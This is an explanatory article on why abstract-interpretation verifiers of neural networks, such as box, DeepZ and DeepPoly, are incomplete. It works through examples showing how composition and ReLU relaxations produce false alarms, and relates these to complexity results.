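# Why abstract-interpretation verifiers of neural networks are incomplete, and how non-linear activations make them imprecise

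## What does an abstract-interpretation verifier do, and what does it mean that it is incomplete?

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network satisfies a stated property for every input in some region. The region usually contains infinitely many inputs, so testing can cover only some of them. Some verifiers use abstract interpretation, a theory of approximation first developed for ordinary software. They compute with a simple geometric shape that contains every value the network could take, and usually some values it can't. If any of these impossible values violate the property, the verifier has to return "unknown" even when the network satisfies the property, which is why it is called incomplete.

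### The network and the property

The networks being verified are mostly feed-forward, meaning that numbers pass through a fixed sequence of layers without looping back. Affine layers alternate with activation layers. An affine layer computes Ax + b, which gives each neuron a weighted sum of the layer's inputs plus a constant. Convolutions, the standard layers of image networks, are also affine. An activation layer then applies a function to each neuron's value separately.

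Three common activation functions are ReLU, the sigmoid and tanh. ReLU, the rectified linear unit, is max(0, x). Its graph is flat at zero for negative inputs, then bends at x = 0 and follows the line y = x. The sigmoid, eˣ/(eˣ + 1), is a smooth S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals ½ at x = 0. Tanh has the same S shape but runs from −1 to 1. Without activation functions, the layers would reduce to a single affine map, and the network would be easy to verify but could learn very little.

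A verification problem is to determine whether a network's output satisfies a condition C for every input x in a region X. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) gives an example from an aircraft collision-avoidance network. If the other aircraft is slow and at least 55,947 feet away, and one's own aircraft is fast, the network's score for "do nothing" must be below 1,500.

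Most of the research concerns a different property, local robustness. A classifier has one output per label and picks the label with the largest output. For an image that the network labels "7", the input region is the set of all images in which each pixel differs from the original by at most some small ε, and the condition is that the output for "7" stays larger than every other output. Nobody can check this by running every image in the region. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, note that a small handwritten-digit image has 784 pixels, so even two permitted values per pixel would give 2⁷⁸⁴ images to run. A proof covers only one image and one ε, and implies nothing about the next picture of a 7.

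### Enclose, propagate, check

The verifier works in three steps.

1. It encloses the input region in a shape of a convenient kind. For the pixel-by-pixel region above, a box (one interval per pixel) fits exactly. Other regions, such as a round ball of images within a given Euclidean distance, fit less well, and the shape has to bulge out beyond them.
2. It pushes the shape through the network one layer at a time. For each operation it has a rule, the abstract transformer, which takes a shape and returns another shape containing everything the operation could produce from points in the first. Chained together, these rules yield a final shape that contains every output the network can produce from the region.
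3. It checks whether the whole of the final shape satisfies the output condition.

A successful check proves the property, because the final shape contains all the real outputs and lies inside C. If the check fails, some point of the final shape lies outside C, and the verifier cannot determine whether that point is a real output or part of the surplus.

*AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example. The function sends (x₁, x₂) to (2x₁ − x₂, x₂), and there are four possible inputs: (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2). The first output is therefore −1, 1, −1 or 2, so the claim that it never falls below −2 is true. A box verifier replaces the four points with the smallest box around them, in which x₁ ranges over [0, 2] and x₂ over [1, 3]. That box includes the corner (0, 3), which is not an input, and there the first output is −3. The verifier computes the range [−3, 3] for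 the first output, so it fails to prove the claim even though the claim is true.

The claim "the first output never falls below 0" is false, because the input (0, 1) gives −1. The verifier computes the same range, [−3, 3], and also fails to prove this claim, so its answer doesn't distinguish the false claim from the earlier true one.

### Soundness, completeness and false alarms

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns either a proof or a counterexample. A false alarm, which some papers call a false positive, is an "unknown" result for a property that is true, such as the first claim above. The three-step procedure is sound by construction, but it does not guarantee completeness.

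For ordinary programs, some such weakness is unavoidable because no tool can decide correctness for every program. Each tool therefore has to give up full automation, generality or completeness (Urban and Miné, 2021, *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*). Patrick Cousot's introduction to the theory, *Abstract Interpretation*, also says that undecidability rules out complete tools.

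ReLU networks are more tractable. They have no loops of unpredictable length, and complete verifiers for them exist. These verifiers encode the network and the negation of the property as a set of constraints, then search for a solution. A solution is a counterexample, and if none exists, the property holds. But this verification problem is NP-complete, and Urban and Miné report that complete methods generally need several hours for networks with hundreds or thousands of neurons. When Gehr and colleagues compared their verifier with Reluplex, a well-known complete verifier, on networks of 1,200 neurons or more, theirs took a few minutes and Reluplex took hours. So for ReLU networks, designers choose to accept incompleteness in exchange for speed, and it makes sense to ask how much completeness they could recover.

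A soundness guarantee may not hold for the network as it actually runs, because many proofs assume the network computes with exact real numbers, while actual networks round at every operation. Albarghouthi cites work showing that a network verified over the reals may fail to be robust at the level of bits. Some abstract-interpretation verifiers therefore round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, which makes the shapes slightly larger but keeps the proofs valid for the arithmetic the machine performs.

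Unlike the verifier, an adversarial attack can disprove the property but cannot prove it. The attack searches the region, typically using the network's gradients, for an input that the network gets wrong. Any such input is a counterexample that shows the property is false. If the attack finds none, a better attack might still succeed. People therefore run both a verifier and an attack. Suppose an attack breaks 10 of 100 test images and a verifier proves 70 robust. The true number of robust images is then between 70 and 90. Each of the remaining 20 is either a robust image that the verifier could not prove robust or a non-robust image that the attack failed to break.

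### From programs to networks

Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced abstract interpretation in 1977 as a general theory of approximating what programs do. Its best-known industrial application is probably Astrée, which checks aircraft control software for run-time errors. According to Urban and Miné, Astrée combines more than 40 kinds of abstraction and handles programs of a few million lines with very few false alarms. To achieve this, its developers had to tailor it heavily to one class of program and one class of error.

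In 2018, Gehr and colleagues applied abstract interpretation to neural networks with AI2, which proved robustness properties of convolutional networks with 53,000 neurons. AI2 used a generic rule for ReLU that cut the shape in two at zero, processed each half separately, then wrapped a new shape around both results. In *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (2018), Singh, Gehr and colleagues found this rule slow and imprecise. Their verifier, DeepZ, replaced it with a direct rule for ReLU and added rules for sigmoid and tanh, which AI2 did not support. In 2019, largely the same group introduced DeepPoly, which uses a new kind of shape designed for neural networks.

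### Boxes, zonotopes and DeepPoly

The kind of shape a verifier uses is its abstract domain. Three domains matter most for what follows, and a toy network from the DeepPoly paper shows how they differ. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each anywhere in [−1, 1], and computes

- p = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and q = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),
- r = ReLU(p + q) and s = ReLU(p − q),
- the outputs y₁ = r + s + 1 and y₂ = s.

The property is that y₁ always exceeds y₂. It is true because y₁ − y₂ equals r + 1 and r is never negative. The important intermediate quantity is p + q, whose exact range is [0, 2].

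A **box** gives each neuron its own interval and records no relation between neurons. Here p and q each get [0, 2], so p + q gets [0, 4]. The sum cannot actually reach 4, because p and q would both have to equal 2, which requires x₂ to be both 1 and −1. Separate intervals cannot express that conflict. At the output, the box puts y₁ in [1, 7] and y₂ in [0, 2]. These intervals overlap, so the verifier answers "unknown", which is a false alarm. Albarghouthi gives a simpler example, a network that adds x to −x. Its output is always 0, but for x in [0, 1] the box returns [−1, 1].

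A **zonotope** writes each neuron as a linear expression in shared error terms e₁, e₂ and so on, each ranging over [−1, 1]. Because neurons share terms, the terms can cancel, and x + (−x) comes out as exactly 0. In the toy network x₁ = e₁ and x₂ = e₂. Affine layers are exact. ReLU is not linear, so the DeepZ rule adds a fresh error term each time a neuron's input can take either sign:

p = 0.5 + 0.5e₁ + 0.5e₂ + 0.5e₃
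q = 0.5 + 0.5e₁ − 0.5e₂ + 0.5e₄

In the sum, the e₂ terms cancel, leaving 1 + e₁ + 0.5e₃ + 0.5e₄, with range [−1, 3]. The upper limit is tighter than the box's 4, but the lower limit is looser than the box's because it allows negative values, which a sum of two ReLU outputs can never take. The proof still succeeds because s cancels from y₁ − y₂, leaving the difference in [0.25, 4].

The **DeepPoly** domain keeps, for each neuron, one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound in terms of earlier neurons, together with a plain interval. For the toy network its ReLU rule gives

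0 ≤ p ≤ 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 1
0 ≤ q ≤ 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1

Adding these yields 0 ≤ p + q ≤ x₁ + 2, and since x₁ is at most 1, the range is [0, 3]. The verifier replaces each neuron by its bounds in terms of earlier neurons until only the inputs remain, and only then puts in numbers. This procedure, called back-substitution, provides most of the precision. In an example from Singh and colleagues, DeepPoly's intervals for the two outputs are [1, 5.5] and [0, 2], which overlap, so comparing them would not prove that y₁ is greater than y₂. Treating y₁ − y₂ as one extra neuron and substituting back to the inputs gives [1, 4], which does prove it.

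| | Range of p + q | Range of y₁ − y₂ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | [0, 2] | [1, 3] | true |
| Box | [0, 4] | [−1, 7] | unknown |
| Zonotope (DeepZ rule) | [−1, 3] | [0.25, 4] | proved |
| DeepPoly | [0, 3] | [1, 4] | proved |

Even the tightest of these ranges is wider than the exact one. The difference y₁ − y₂ always stays below 3.5, but all three domains fail to prove this and raise a false alarm.

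Machine-learning researchers derived almost the same computation as DeepPoly in a different way, and they call it bound propagation. Their best-known method is CROWN (2018), which also encloses each activation between two straight lines and substitutes backwards to the input. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) describes CROWN and DeepPoly as the same greedy strategy, though it notes that each has features of its own. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) uses "CROWN/DeepPoly" for the pair. Machine-learning researchers also call the box interval bound propagation.

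Papers have since mixed the two vocabularies. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) describes a tool that first runs a quick interval pass through the network and then tightens the results with backward CROWN passes. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) uses DeepPoly and explains the last step, which turns a linear bound into a number. When each input may move by at most ε from a centre, the largest value of a linear expression is its value at the centre plus ε times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. For x₁ + 2 in the toy network, with centre 0 and ε = 1, that is 2 + 1 = 3, the same upper limit as before. CROWN would do the same arithmetic, so the reasons DeepPoly's bounds are loose mostly apply to CROWN's as well.

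## Why does abstraction lose information even when every step is done as well as possible?

A verifier can raise false alarms even when each transformer adds as little surplus as the domain allows. Abstract interpretation theory defines such transformers exactly, and it also shows that a chain of them can add far more surplus than the domain requires.

### The best transformer

Two functions connect sets of values with shapes. The abstraction α takes a set and returns the smallest shape that contains it. The concretisation γ takes a shape and returns all the points in it. For intervals of integers, α({0, 1, 2, 5}) = [0, 5], and γ([0, 5]) = {0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5}, so the round trip has added 3 and 4. The two functions form a Galois connection if, for every set c and every shape a,

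α(c) ≤ a exactly when c ⊆ γ(a),

where ≤ between shapes means "is contained in". A shape then encloses c only if it is at least as large as α(c), which makes α(c) the one best description of c.

Let f be an operation of the network, applied to a whole set of values at once. A transformer f# for it is sound if α(f(c)) ≤ f#(α(c)) for every set c. The best transformer is α∘f∘γ, which applies f to every point in the shape and returns the smallest shape that contains the results. The Cousots proved in 1979 that a transformer is sound if and only if its results are always at least as large as those of the best one (Giacobazzi and Ranzato, 2025, *The Best of Abstract Interpretations*). For boxes and the sum x₁ + x₂, the best transformer adds the two lower limits to get the new lower limit and the two upper limits to get the new upper limit, and no sound rule that returns an interval can give a tighter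 one.

### What "complete" means for an abstraction

An abstraction is complete for f if some transformer f# satisfies

α∘f = f#∘α.

The left side applies the operation to the actual set and then describes the result, while the right side describes the set first and computes only with that description. If the two sides are equal, the details that α discarded made no difference to the description of the result. Only the best transformer can satisfy the equation, so if it fails, every other transformer for the same domain fails too. Completeness therefore depends only on the operation and the domain.

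Interval analysis can lose information when it computes an absolute value. In *A Logic for Locally Complete Abstract Interpretations* (2021), Bruni, Giacobazzi and colleagues consider the inputs −7 and 7. Both have absolute value 7, so the exact result is [7, 7]. But if the analysis first replaces the inputs with [−7, 7], the smallest interval containing both, the result is [0, 7], which includes 0, so the analysis can no longer prove that the output is positive.

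ReLU, on the other hand, is complete on intervals. It never decreases, so its smallest and largest outputs come from its smallest and largest inputs, which α preserves. Bruni and colleagues point out that ReLU is complete even though the two tests inside it, x < 0 and x ≥ 0, are both incomplete. For example, the test x ≥ 0 keeps only 1 from the inputs −1 and 1, but keeps [0, 1] from the interval [−1, 1]. An analyser that checks each test separately therefore can't establish that ReLU as a whole is complete.

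A complete abstraction does not by itself make a verifier complete. Giacobazzi, Logozzo and Ranzato (2015) prove in *Analyzing Program Analyses* that an analysis raises no false alarm if the abstraction is complete for the whole program and the domain can express the property exactly. The second condition matters for classifiers, because no box expresses "y₁ is greater than y₂". Suppose a network's only outputs are (1, 0) and (3, 2), which both satisfy this property. The smallest box around them also contains (1, 2), which violates it, so even a perfect box analysis can't prove the property. Treating y₁ − y₂ as an extra neuron, as in the toy network, avoids this problem, because an interval can express "this neuron is positive".

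Completeness also differs from exactness. A transformer is exact if f∘γ = γ∘f#, meaning that its output shape contains the actual results of the input shape and nothing else. Miné's course notes *Approximations* use the example of doubling an integer. The best interval rule sends [0, 1] to [0, 2], which includes the impossible value 1, so it is not exact. It is still complete, because the smallest and largest values are always right. Addition on boxes of real numbers is exact, because every number in [0, 2] is the sum of two numbers in [0, 1]. But it is incomplete, because the points (0, 1) and (1, 0) both have sum 1, and the box around them gives [0, 2].

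### Best steps do not compose into a best result

Let x₁ and x₂ range over [−1, 1], and compute

- y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂,
- z = (y₁ + y₂)/2.

The second line undoes the first, so z = x₁ and its exact range is [−1, 1].

The best box for the first step puts y₁ and y₂ each in [−2, 2]. Both intervals are exact, since y₁ and y₂ each reach −2 and 2. But the pair (y₁, y₂) can only lie in a diamond with corners (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2), which fills half the box. The best transformer for the second step has to account for every point of the box, including the corner (2, 2), where z = 2. It therefore returns [−2, 2], which is twice as wide as the true range, even though neither step contains a mistake.

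The error also multiplies as layers are added. If we add a second output, (y₁ − y₂)/2, which equals x₂, the two layers together return their inputs unchanged, but the output box is twice as wide as the input box. After ten such pairs of layers, the box verifier computes a range of [−1024, 1024] for a value that always lies in [−1, 1].

Composing best transformers can lose precision even with a single variable. Giacobazzi and Ranzato give an example with two programs run in sequence. The first leaves even integers alone and adds 1 to odd ones, and the second returns 0 for even integers and 1 for odd ones, so the final result is always 0. On the interval [0, 1], the first program produces 0 and 2, and the smallest interval containing both is [0, 2]. That interval also includes 1, so the second step returns [0, 1]. The interval lost the gap between 0 and 2, whereas the box in the network example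 lost a relation between two neurons.

They also prove that the composition is the best one exactly when the second operation is complete for the sets that the first produces from shapes in the domain. A box verifier therefore loses no avoidable precision at its first operation, because the input region is a box. Avoidable loss starts at the second operation, when the real set has a different shape, such as the diamond.

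Zonotopes avoid this loss. In the example, y₁ = e₁ + e₂ and y₂ = e₁ − e₂, so z = e₁, with range [−1, 1]. An affine map sends a zonotope to another zonotope, so the rule for affine layers is exact. An exact first step adds no imprecision when composed with later steps, so zonotopes start to lose information only at the activations.

But "best" is harder to define for zonotopes and convex polyhedra. Mastroeni and Pasqua, in *Domain Precision in Galois Connection-less Abstract Interpretation*, list both among the domains that have no Galois connection, because some sets have no smallest enclosing shape. In the plane, for example, zonotopes are the convex polygons that look the same after half a turn. One can extend a triangle to a parallelogram in three ways, and the only region common to all three parallelograms is the triangle itself. Since the triangle isn't a zonotope, it has no smallest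 enclosing zonotope, and the designer has to choose one of several equally defensible ones. The choice may not be monotone: the shape chosen for a smaller set may extend outside the one chosen for a larger set. Doing a step "as well as possible" in a zonotope verifier therefore often means making a reasonable choice, and a different choice may turn out to give a more precise result at a later layer.

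### The same function, written differently

If composition loses information, the result will depend on how a function is split into steps. For example, 2x − x equals x. For x in [−1, 1], a box verifier computes [−2, 2] for 2x, subtracts [−1, 1] and gets [−3, 3]. If the same function is written as x, the verifier gets [−1, 1].

*Abstract Extensionality* (Bruni, Giacobazzi and colleagues, 2020) studies this dependence for programs in general. Two of its example programs start with x = 10. The first subtracts 1 while x is greater than 0, and the second subtracts 2 while x is greater than 1. Both end with x = 0. Interval analysis proves this for the first, but for the second it can only prove that x ends in [0, 1], because the interval [0, 10] includes the odd numbers that the program skips. The paper proves that for every abstraction except two trivial ones, there are two programs that compute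 the same function but for which the analysis gives different results. The trivial ones are the abstraction that keeps every set exactly and the one so coarse that it can't tell any two programs apart. Programmers can use the theorem to obfuscate code, by rewriting a program so that a given analysis fails on it.

A small ReLU network has the same problem even with zonotopes. The function x is also ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). For x = e₁, the DeepZ rule gives

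ReLU(x) = 0.25 + 0.5e₁ + 0.25e₂
ReLU(−x) = 0.25 − 0.5e₁ + 0.25e₃

and the difference is e₁ + 0.25e₂ − 0.25e₃, with range [−1.5, 1.5]. Oddly, boxes get this one right, because each ReLU lies in [0, 1] and the difference of the two intervals is [−1, 1]. Every box is a zonotope, so one might expect zonotopes to do at least as well. Giacobazzi and colleagues describe the same effect in program analysis, where refining a domain that is complete for some program can make it incomplete for that program.

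Robustness depends only on the function a network computes, but a verifier's result also depends on the weights. The same verifier can succeed on one network and fail on another that classifies every image identically.

### Can one repair the domain?

In 2000 Giacobazzi, Ranzato and Scozzari found a systematic way to make a domain complete for a given function f by adding as few shapes as possible. The resulting domain is called the complete shell. The construction, which *Making Abstract Domains Condensing* restates, takes each shape already in the domain and adds the largest sets that f maps inside it, along with all intersections. This step is repeated until nothing new appears. The construction requires f to be continuous in an order-theoretic sense, which is true of any function applied point by point to a set, including every layer of a network.

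For z = (y₁ + y₂)/2 and the interval [−1, 1], the largest set that the function maps into the interval is the diagonal strip −2 ≤ y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2, which is not a box. Once the domain contains such strips, the verifier can enclose the diamond in the intersection of the box and the strip, and it then bounds z by [−1, 1].

Making intervals complete for every affine function requires adding every half-space, and the intersections of half-spaces give all closed convex sets. This larger domain loses nothing at affine layers but is no longer complete for ReLU. Take the two points (1, −5) and (−5, 1). ReLU sends them to (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the smallest convex set containing these outputs is the segment between them, where the coordinates always sum to 1. If the verifier encloses the original points first, it gets a segment that passes through (−2, −2), which ReLU sends to (0, 0), outside the output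 segment. Repairing this requires adding the set where ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) ≥ 1, which isn't convex. Boxes, by contrast, lose information at affine layers but not at ReLU. Giacobazzi and colleagues expect that refining a domain for every assignment and test in a program would in most practical cases lead back to the original sets, with no abstraction left.

A weaker requirement is that the analysis of one particular program give the best result the domain can express. This is harder to achieve with a minimal refinement of the domain, since Giacobazzi and Ranzato prove that a smallest refinement with this property need not exist.

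Giacobazzi and colleagues prove that, among domains a computer can work with, only two trivial ones are complete for all programs. One keeps every set exactly, and the other always answers "don't know". Their proof uses a set S that the domain can only enclose in a shape with extra points, one of those extra points c, and a point b outside the shape. They construct a program that returns each point of S unchanged, sends c to b and runs forever on any other input. Running the program on S gives exactly S, which still fits in the original shape. But the analysis runs on the whole shape, which contains c, so its result must also include b and is therefore larger than the original shape.

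This argument also applies to computations that always finish. A ReLU network can represent any continuous function made of finitely many affine pieces, so it can leave every point of the earlier diamond where it is and send the corner (2, 2) of the diamond's box to (10, 10). If the layer that computes y₁ and y₂ comes before this network, every sound verifier that stores only a box between the two parts will fail to prove that the outputs stay below 3.

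Completeness for all inputs is thus too strong a requirement, and Bruni and colleagues proposed local completeness, which requires the equation to hold only for a given input set. The absolute value and the two tests inside ReLU are locally complete for any set of numbers that all have the same sign. This weaker condition fits neural network verification well, since a verifier deals with one input region at a time. *Partial (In)Completeness in Abstract Interpretation* (Campion, Dalla Preda and Giacobazzi, 2022) instead relaxes the equation by allowing an error, and derives an upper bound on how much error accumulates.

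Carpenter and Giacobazzi (2026), in *Elusive but Coverable*, prove that for a non-trivial domain no algorithm can list exactly the programs that are locally complete for a given input. An algorithm can still list enough programs to include at least one for every function in the class. Their result concerns arbitrary programs, but for a single ReLU network and a box, one can always compute each neuron's exact range and compare it with the verifier's, although this may take exponential time.

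### Undecidability or complexity?

Rice's theorem, a common explanation for false alarms that Urban and Miné give for ordinary software, does not explain them for fixed feed-forward networks. Under the theorem, no algorithm can decide any non-trivial property of the function that an arbitrary program computes, but this relies on programs that may run forever. A fixed feed-forward network always stops after the same number of operations. Even a standard recurrent network, as Albarghouthi notes, repeats its loop only once per element of the input, so one can unroll it for any given input length.

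If linear inequalities describe the input region and the property, a simple but slow procedure can always determine whether a ReLU network satisfies the property. The procedure checks every combination of negative and non-negative inputs to the ReLUs, of which there are at most 2ⁿ for n ReLUs. The network is affine within each combination, so linear programming can determine whether a violating input exists there. Undecidability therefore can't be the reason that verifiers of such networks are incomplete.

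The obstacle to exact verification is computation time. The Reluplex paper (Katz et al., 2017) proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a given property is NP-hard. The problem is also in NP, because anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it. Deciding whether the property holds is the complementary problem, so it is coNP-complete. A sound polynomial-time verifier that never raised a false alarm would return "proved" for every true property and "unknown" for every false one, which would solve this coNP-complete problem in polynomial time and imply P = NP. Unless P = NP, every sound polynomial-time verifier, including box, DeepZ and DeepPoly, must therefore raise false alarms on some ReLU networks. There must be infinitely many such networks, because a designer could fix a finite number of failures by storing the answers in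 a table.

*Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) shows that the problem remains NP-complete even for feed-forward ReLU networks with at most four neurons in each hidden layer. The problem becomes harder as the networks get deeper.

The false alarms in the examples above come from composition. The complexity result adds that no choice of domain can remove all such losses of precision and keep the analysis fast. A domain of finite unions of polyhedra, for example, would be exact for affine and ReLU layers, but the number of pieces could double with every neuron. The result is about the worst case, so it doesn't identify the networks on which a verifier will fail. It also doesn't explain the box verifier's failure on 2x − x, an easy problem that zonotopes solve.

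Rice's theorem does become relevant when a network runs repeatedly on its own output, as when a neural controller steers a system step by step. Bournez and colleagues prove that a ReLU network of width four, applied repeatedly, can simulate any Turing machine. They store the machine's tape in the base-4 digits of a number, using 1 for a 0 on the tape and 3 for a 1. This leaves a gap between the two cases, so a continuous function can read the first digit. Most points in the input region are not valid tapes, so one of the network's four coordinates permanently flags any input whose simulation reads an invalid digit.

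This construction shows that the difficulty depends on how long the network runs. Deciding whether the system can reach a bad state is NP-complete if the bound on the number of steps is written in unary, so that a bound of 1,000 takes 1,000 symbols. The problem is complete for NEXP, the exponential-time counterpart of NP, if the bound is written in binary, and it is undecidable if there is no bound. A complete verifier can therefore exist for checking whether a ReLU controller keeps a system safe for the next hundred steps, but no complete verifier can exist for checking, across all such systems, whether the controller keeps the system safe forever.

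## What is lost at a single ReLU?

Zonotopes and DeepPoly both represent affine layers exactly, so their imprecision starts at the activations. Whether a ReLU adds imprecision depends on its pre-activation bounds, the lower bound l and upper bound u that the verifier has computed for its input.

### Stable and unstable neurons

If l ≥ 0, the input x is never negative and the output y equals x. If u ≤ 0, the output is always 0. In both cases the neuron is stable: over the region being verified, it is a linear function. A zonotope copies the input's expression or writes 0, DeepPoly uses y = x or y = 0 as both its lower and its upper line, and neither loses anything. (Sigmoid and tanh neurons are never stable in this sense, because their graphs curve everywhere.)

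If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable. Its graph over [l, u] bends at 0, so no single linear expression matches it, and the verifier has to enclose the graph in a larger region.

Larger input regions make more neurons unstable. Singh and colleagues ran DeepZ on a handwritten-digit network that had 34,688 hidden neurons and was trained to resist attacks. As ε rose from 0.1 to 0.2 to 0.3, the average running time rose from 5 to 7 to 17 seconds, because DeepZ adds one error term per unstable neuron. The share of images it proved robust fell from 97% to 79% to 37%. Part of that fall may reflect an actual loss of robustness rather than DeepZ's imprecision, since a larger region is more likely to contain an image that fools the network.

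### Four ways to enclose the bend

With the neuron's input x on the horizontal axis and its output y on the vertical axis, the graph consists of a segment from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and a segment from (0, 0) to (u, u). Every sound enclosure must contain both segments.

The **box** is 0 ≤ y ≤ u. It gives the exact range of y but doesn't record which inputs produce which outputs.

The **DeepZ band** is a parallelogram whose long sides have slope λ = u/(u − l):

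λx ≤ y ≤ λ(x − l)

The upper side passes through both ends of the graph, and the lower side touches the graph at the bend. As a zonotope expression, this is

y = λx + μ + μe, with μ = −ul/(2(u − l)),

where e is a new error term and μ is half the height of the band. The λx part keeps the connection to the input, and the μe part is the loss, because e varies independently of every other term in the network.

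Singh and colleagues chose this slope by minimising the parallelogram's area. For a slope s below λ, the area is (1 − s)u(u − l), which shrinks as s rises. Above λ it is −sl(u − l), which grows, so the minimum is at λ. Minimising the volume of the whole output zonotope instead would take too much computation and prevent the verifier from treating neurons separately. The rule is still in use, for example in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026).

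**DeepPoly** uses the same upper line but a different lower one, choosing between y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x to minimize the area between the two lines. It chooses y ≥ 0 when u ≤ −l and y ≥ x otherwise. With y ≥ x, DeepPoly also records [l, u] as the interval for y, even though a ReLU's output is never negative. Singh and colleagues explain that later steps rely on the interval covering everything the two lines allow.

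The **triangle** keeps both lower lines:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ λ(x − l)

This triangle is the convex hull of the graph, so no convex enclosure of this one neuron can be smaller. DeepPoly doesn't use it because the number of constraints could grow exponentially. If a neuron in the next layer sums p such outputs with positive weights, each output has two lower bounding lines, so the sum has 2ᵖ possible lower bounds. A verifier that keeps the triangle has to call a linear-programming solver, which is much slower.

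| Enclosure | Area | l = −1, u = 1 | l = −1, u = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | u(u − l) | 2 | 12 |
| DeepZ band | −ul | 1 | 3 |
| DeepPoly | ½(u − l) times the smaller of u and −l | 1 | 2 |
| Triangle | −½ul | 0.5 | 1.5 |

DeepPoly's area is never larger than DeepZ's, and the two are equal when u = −l. But a smaller area doesn't guarantee a better result later in the network. As in the earlier toy network, DeepZ's band includes values below 0, which the box excludes. For positive inputs, the band's lower side is also higher than DeepPoly's line y = 0.

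### The maximum of two numbers

Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, use a network with a single unstable neuron:

f = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with x₁ and x₂ each in [0, 1].

If x₁ ≥ x₂, then f = x₂ + (x₁ − x₂) = x₁. Otherwise the ReLU outputs 0 and f = x₂. Therefore f is the larger of the two inputs. It never exceeds 1, so the property "f is at most 1.2" is true.

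The ReLU has input a = x₁ − x₂ and output c. The exact range of a is [−1, 1], so l = −1, u = 1 and λ = ½.

**Box.** The output c lies in [0, 1] and so does x₂:

f ≤ 1 + 1 = 2

**DeepZ.** The inputs are x₁ = 0.5 + 0.5e₁ and x₂ = 0.5 + 0.5e₂, and μ = 1/4. Then

a = 0.5e₁ − 0.5e₂
c = 0.5a + 0.25 + 0.25e₃ = 0.25 + 0.25e₁ − 0.25e₂ + 0.25e₃
f = x₂ + c = 0.75 + 0.25e₁ + 0.25e₂ + 0.25e₃

The largest value is 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5.

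**DeepPoly.** The upper line is c ≤ 0.5(a + 1), so

f ≤ x₂ + 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.5 = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5 ≤ 1.5

**Triangle.** The triangle adds a second lower line for c but keeps the same upper line. Only the upper line limits how large f can be, so the result is again 1.5. The solver reaches it at x₁ = x₂ = 1, where a = 0. The true output there is c = 0, but the triangle allows c = 0.5.

All four verifiers therefore answer "unknown", although the pre-activation bounds are exact and the triangle is the tightest convex enclosure of the neuron.

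The enclosures lose the relation c + x₂ ≤ 1. It always holds because c is either x₁ − x₂ or 0, and both are at most 1 − x₂. But each enclosure relates c only to a, and uses the same interval [−1, 1] for a whatever x₂ is. If x₂ = 1, for example, a can only lie in [−1, 0], which would make the neuron stable with output 0.

The slope in the DeepZ and DeepPoly rules lowers the upper limit on f from 2 to 1.5. *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) presents a method without this slope. The method carries exact linear expressions through stable neurons, but replaces the output of each unstable neuron with a fresh variable constrained only by an interval. In this example the interval is [0, 1], so the upper limit on f is 2, the same as with plain boxes.

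Rewriting the network with other ReLUs wouldn't fix the problem, since no single-neuron relaxation gives exact bounds for any ReLU network that computes this maximum. But DeepPoly has a separate rule for max-pooling layers, which compute a maximum directly. That rule takes the largest of the inputs' upper bounds, which here is exactly 1.

### How the error grows with depth

Let m be the network above, and add a third input in [0, 1]:

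g = x₃ + ReLU(m − x₃)

This is the maximum of three numbers, so it too never exceeds 1. DeepPoly has already computed that m lies in [0, 1.5], so it gives m − x₃ the range [−1, 1.5], when the true range is [−1, 1]. The slope of the upper line becomes 1.5/2.5 = 0.6, and

g ≤ x₃ + 0.6(m − x₃ + 1) = 0.4x₃ + 0.6m + 0.6 ≤ 0.4 + 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.9

The first ReLU's error loosens the limit both by making m too large and by widening the interval over which DeepPoly draws the second ReLU's line. If DeepPoly had used the true range [−1, 1], the line's slope would have been 0.5 and the limit 1.75.

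Repeating this step gives the maximum of four, five or more numbers. If DeepPoly's upper bound at one stage is M, its upper bound at the next is M + 1/(M + 1), so the bound grows more and more slowly but without limit.

| Number of inputs | True maximum | Box | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 2.24 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 2.55 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 3.79 |

Loose bounds can also make a stable neuron look unstable. Suppose the layer after the two-input network computes ReLU(f − 1.2). The neuron's input is at most −0.2, so it is stable and always outputs 0. But DeepPoly gives the input the range [−1.2, 0.3], treats the neuron as unstable and allows outputs up to 0.3. If the following layer multiplies this output by 10, the verifier's upper bound is 3 for a quantity that is always 0. In a wide layer this can happen to many neurons, and each further loosens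 the pre-activation bounds of the next layer.

The same process works in reverse. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* points out that tighter pre-activation bounds reduce the number of unstable neurons and shrink the enclosures of those that remain unstable. Tighter bounds also help complete verifiers. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) notes that each ReLU they make stable halves the number of cases the verifier may have to search.

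### Back-substitution

The box and DeepPoly columns in the table differ only because of back-substitution. To find an upper bound for f = x₂ + c, DeepPoly first replaces c with its upper line, 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 0.5. The two x₂ terms then have coefficients 1 and −0.5, so half of x₂ cancels. Using the intervals for x₂ and c directly would give an upper bound of 2. If DeepPoly skipped back-substitution throughout the chain of maxima, its results would be the same as the box's.

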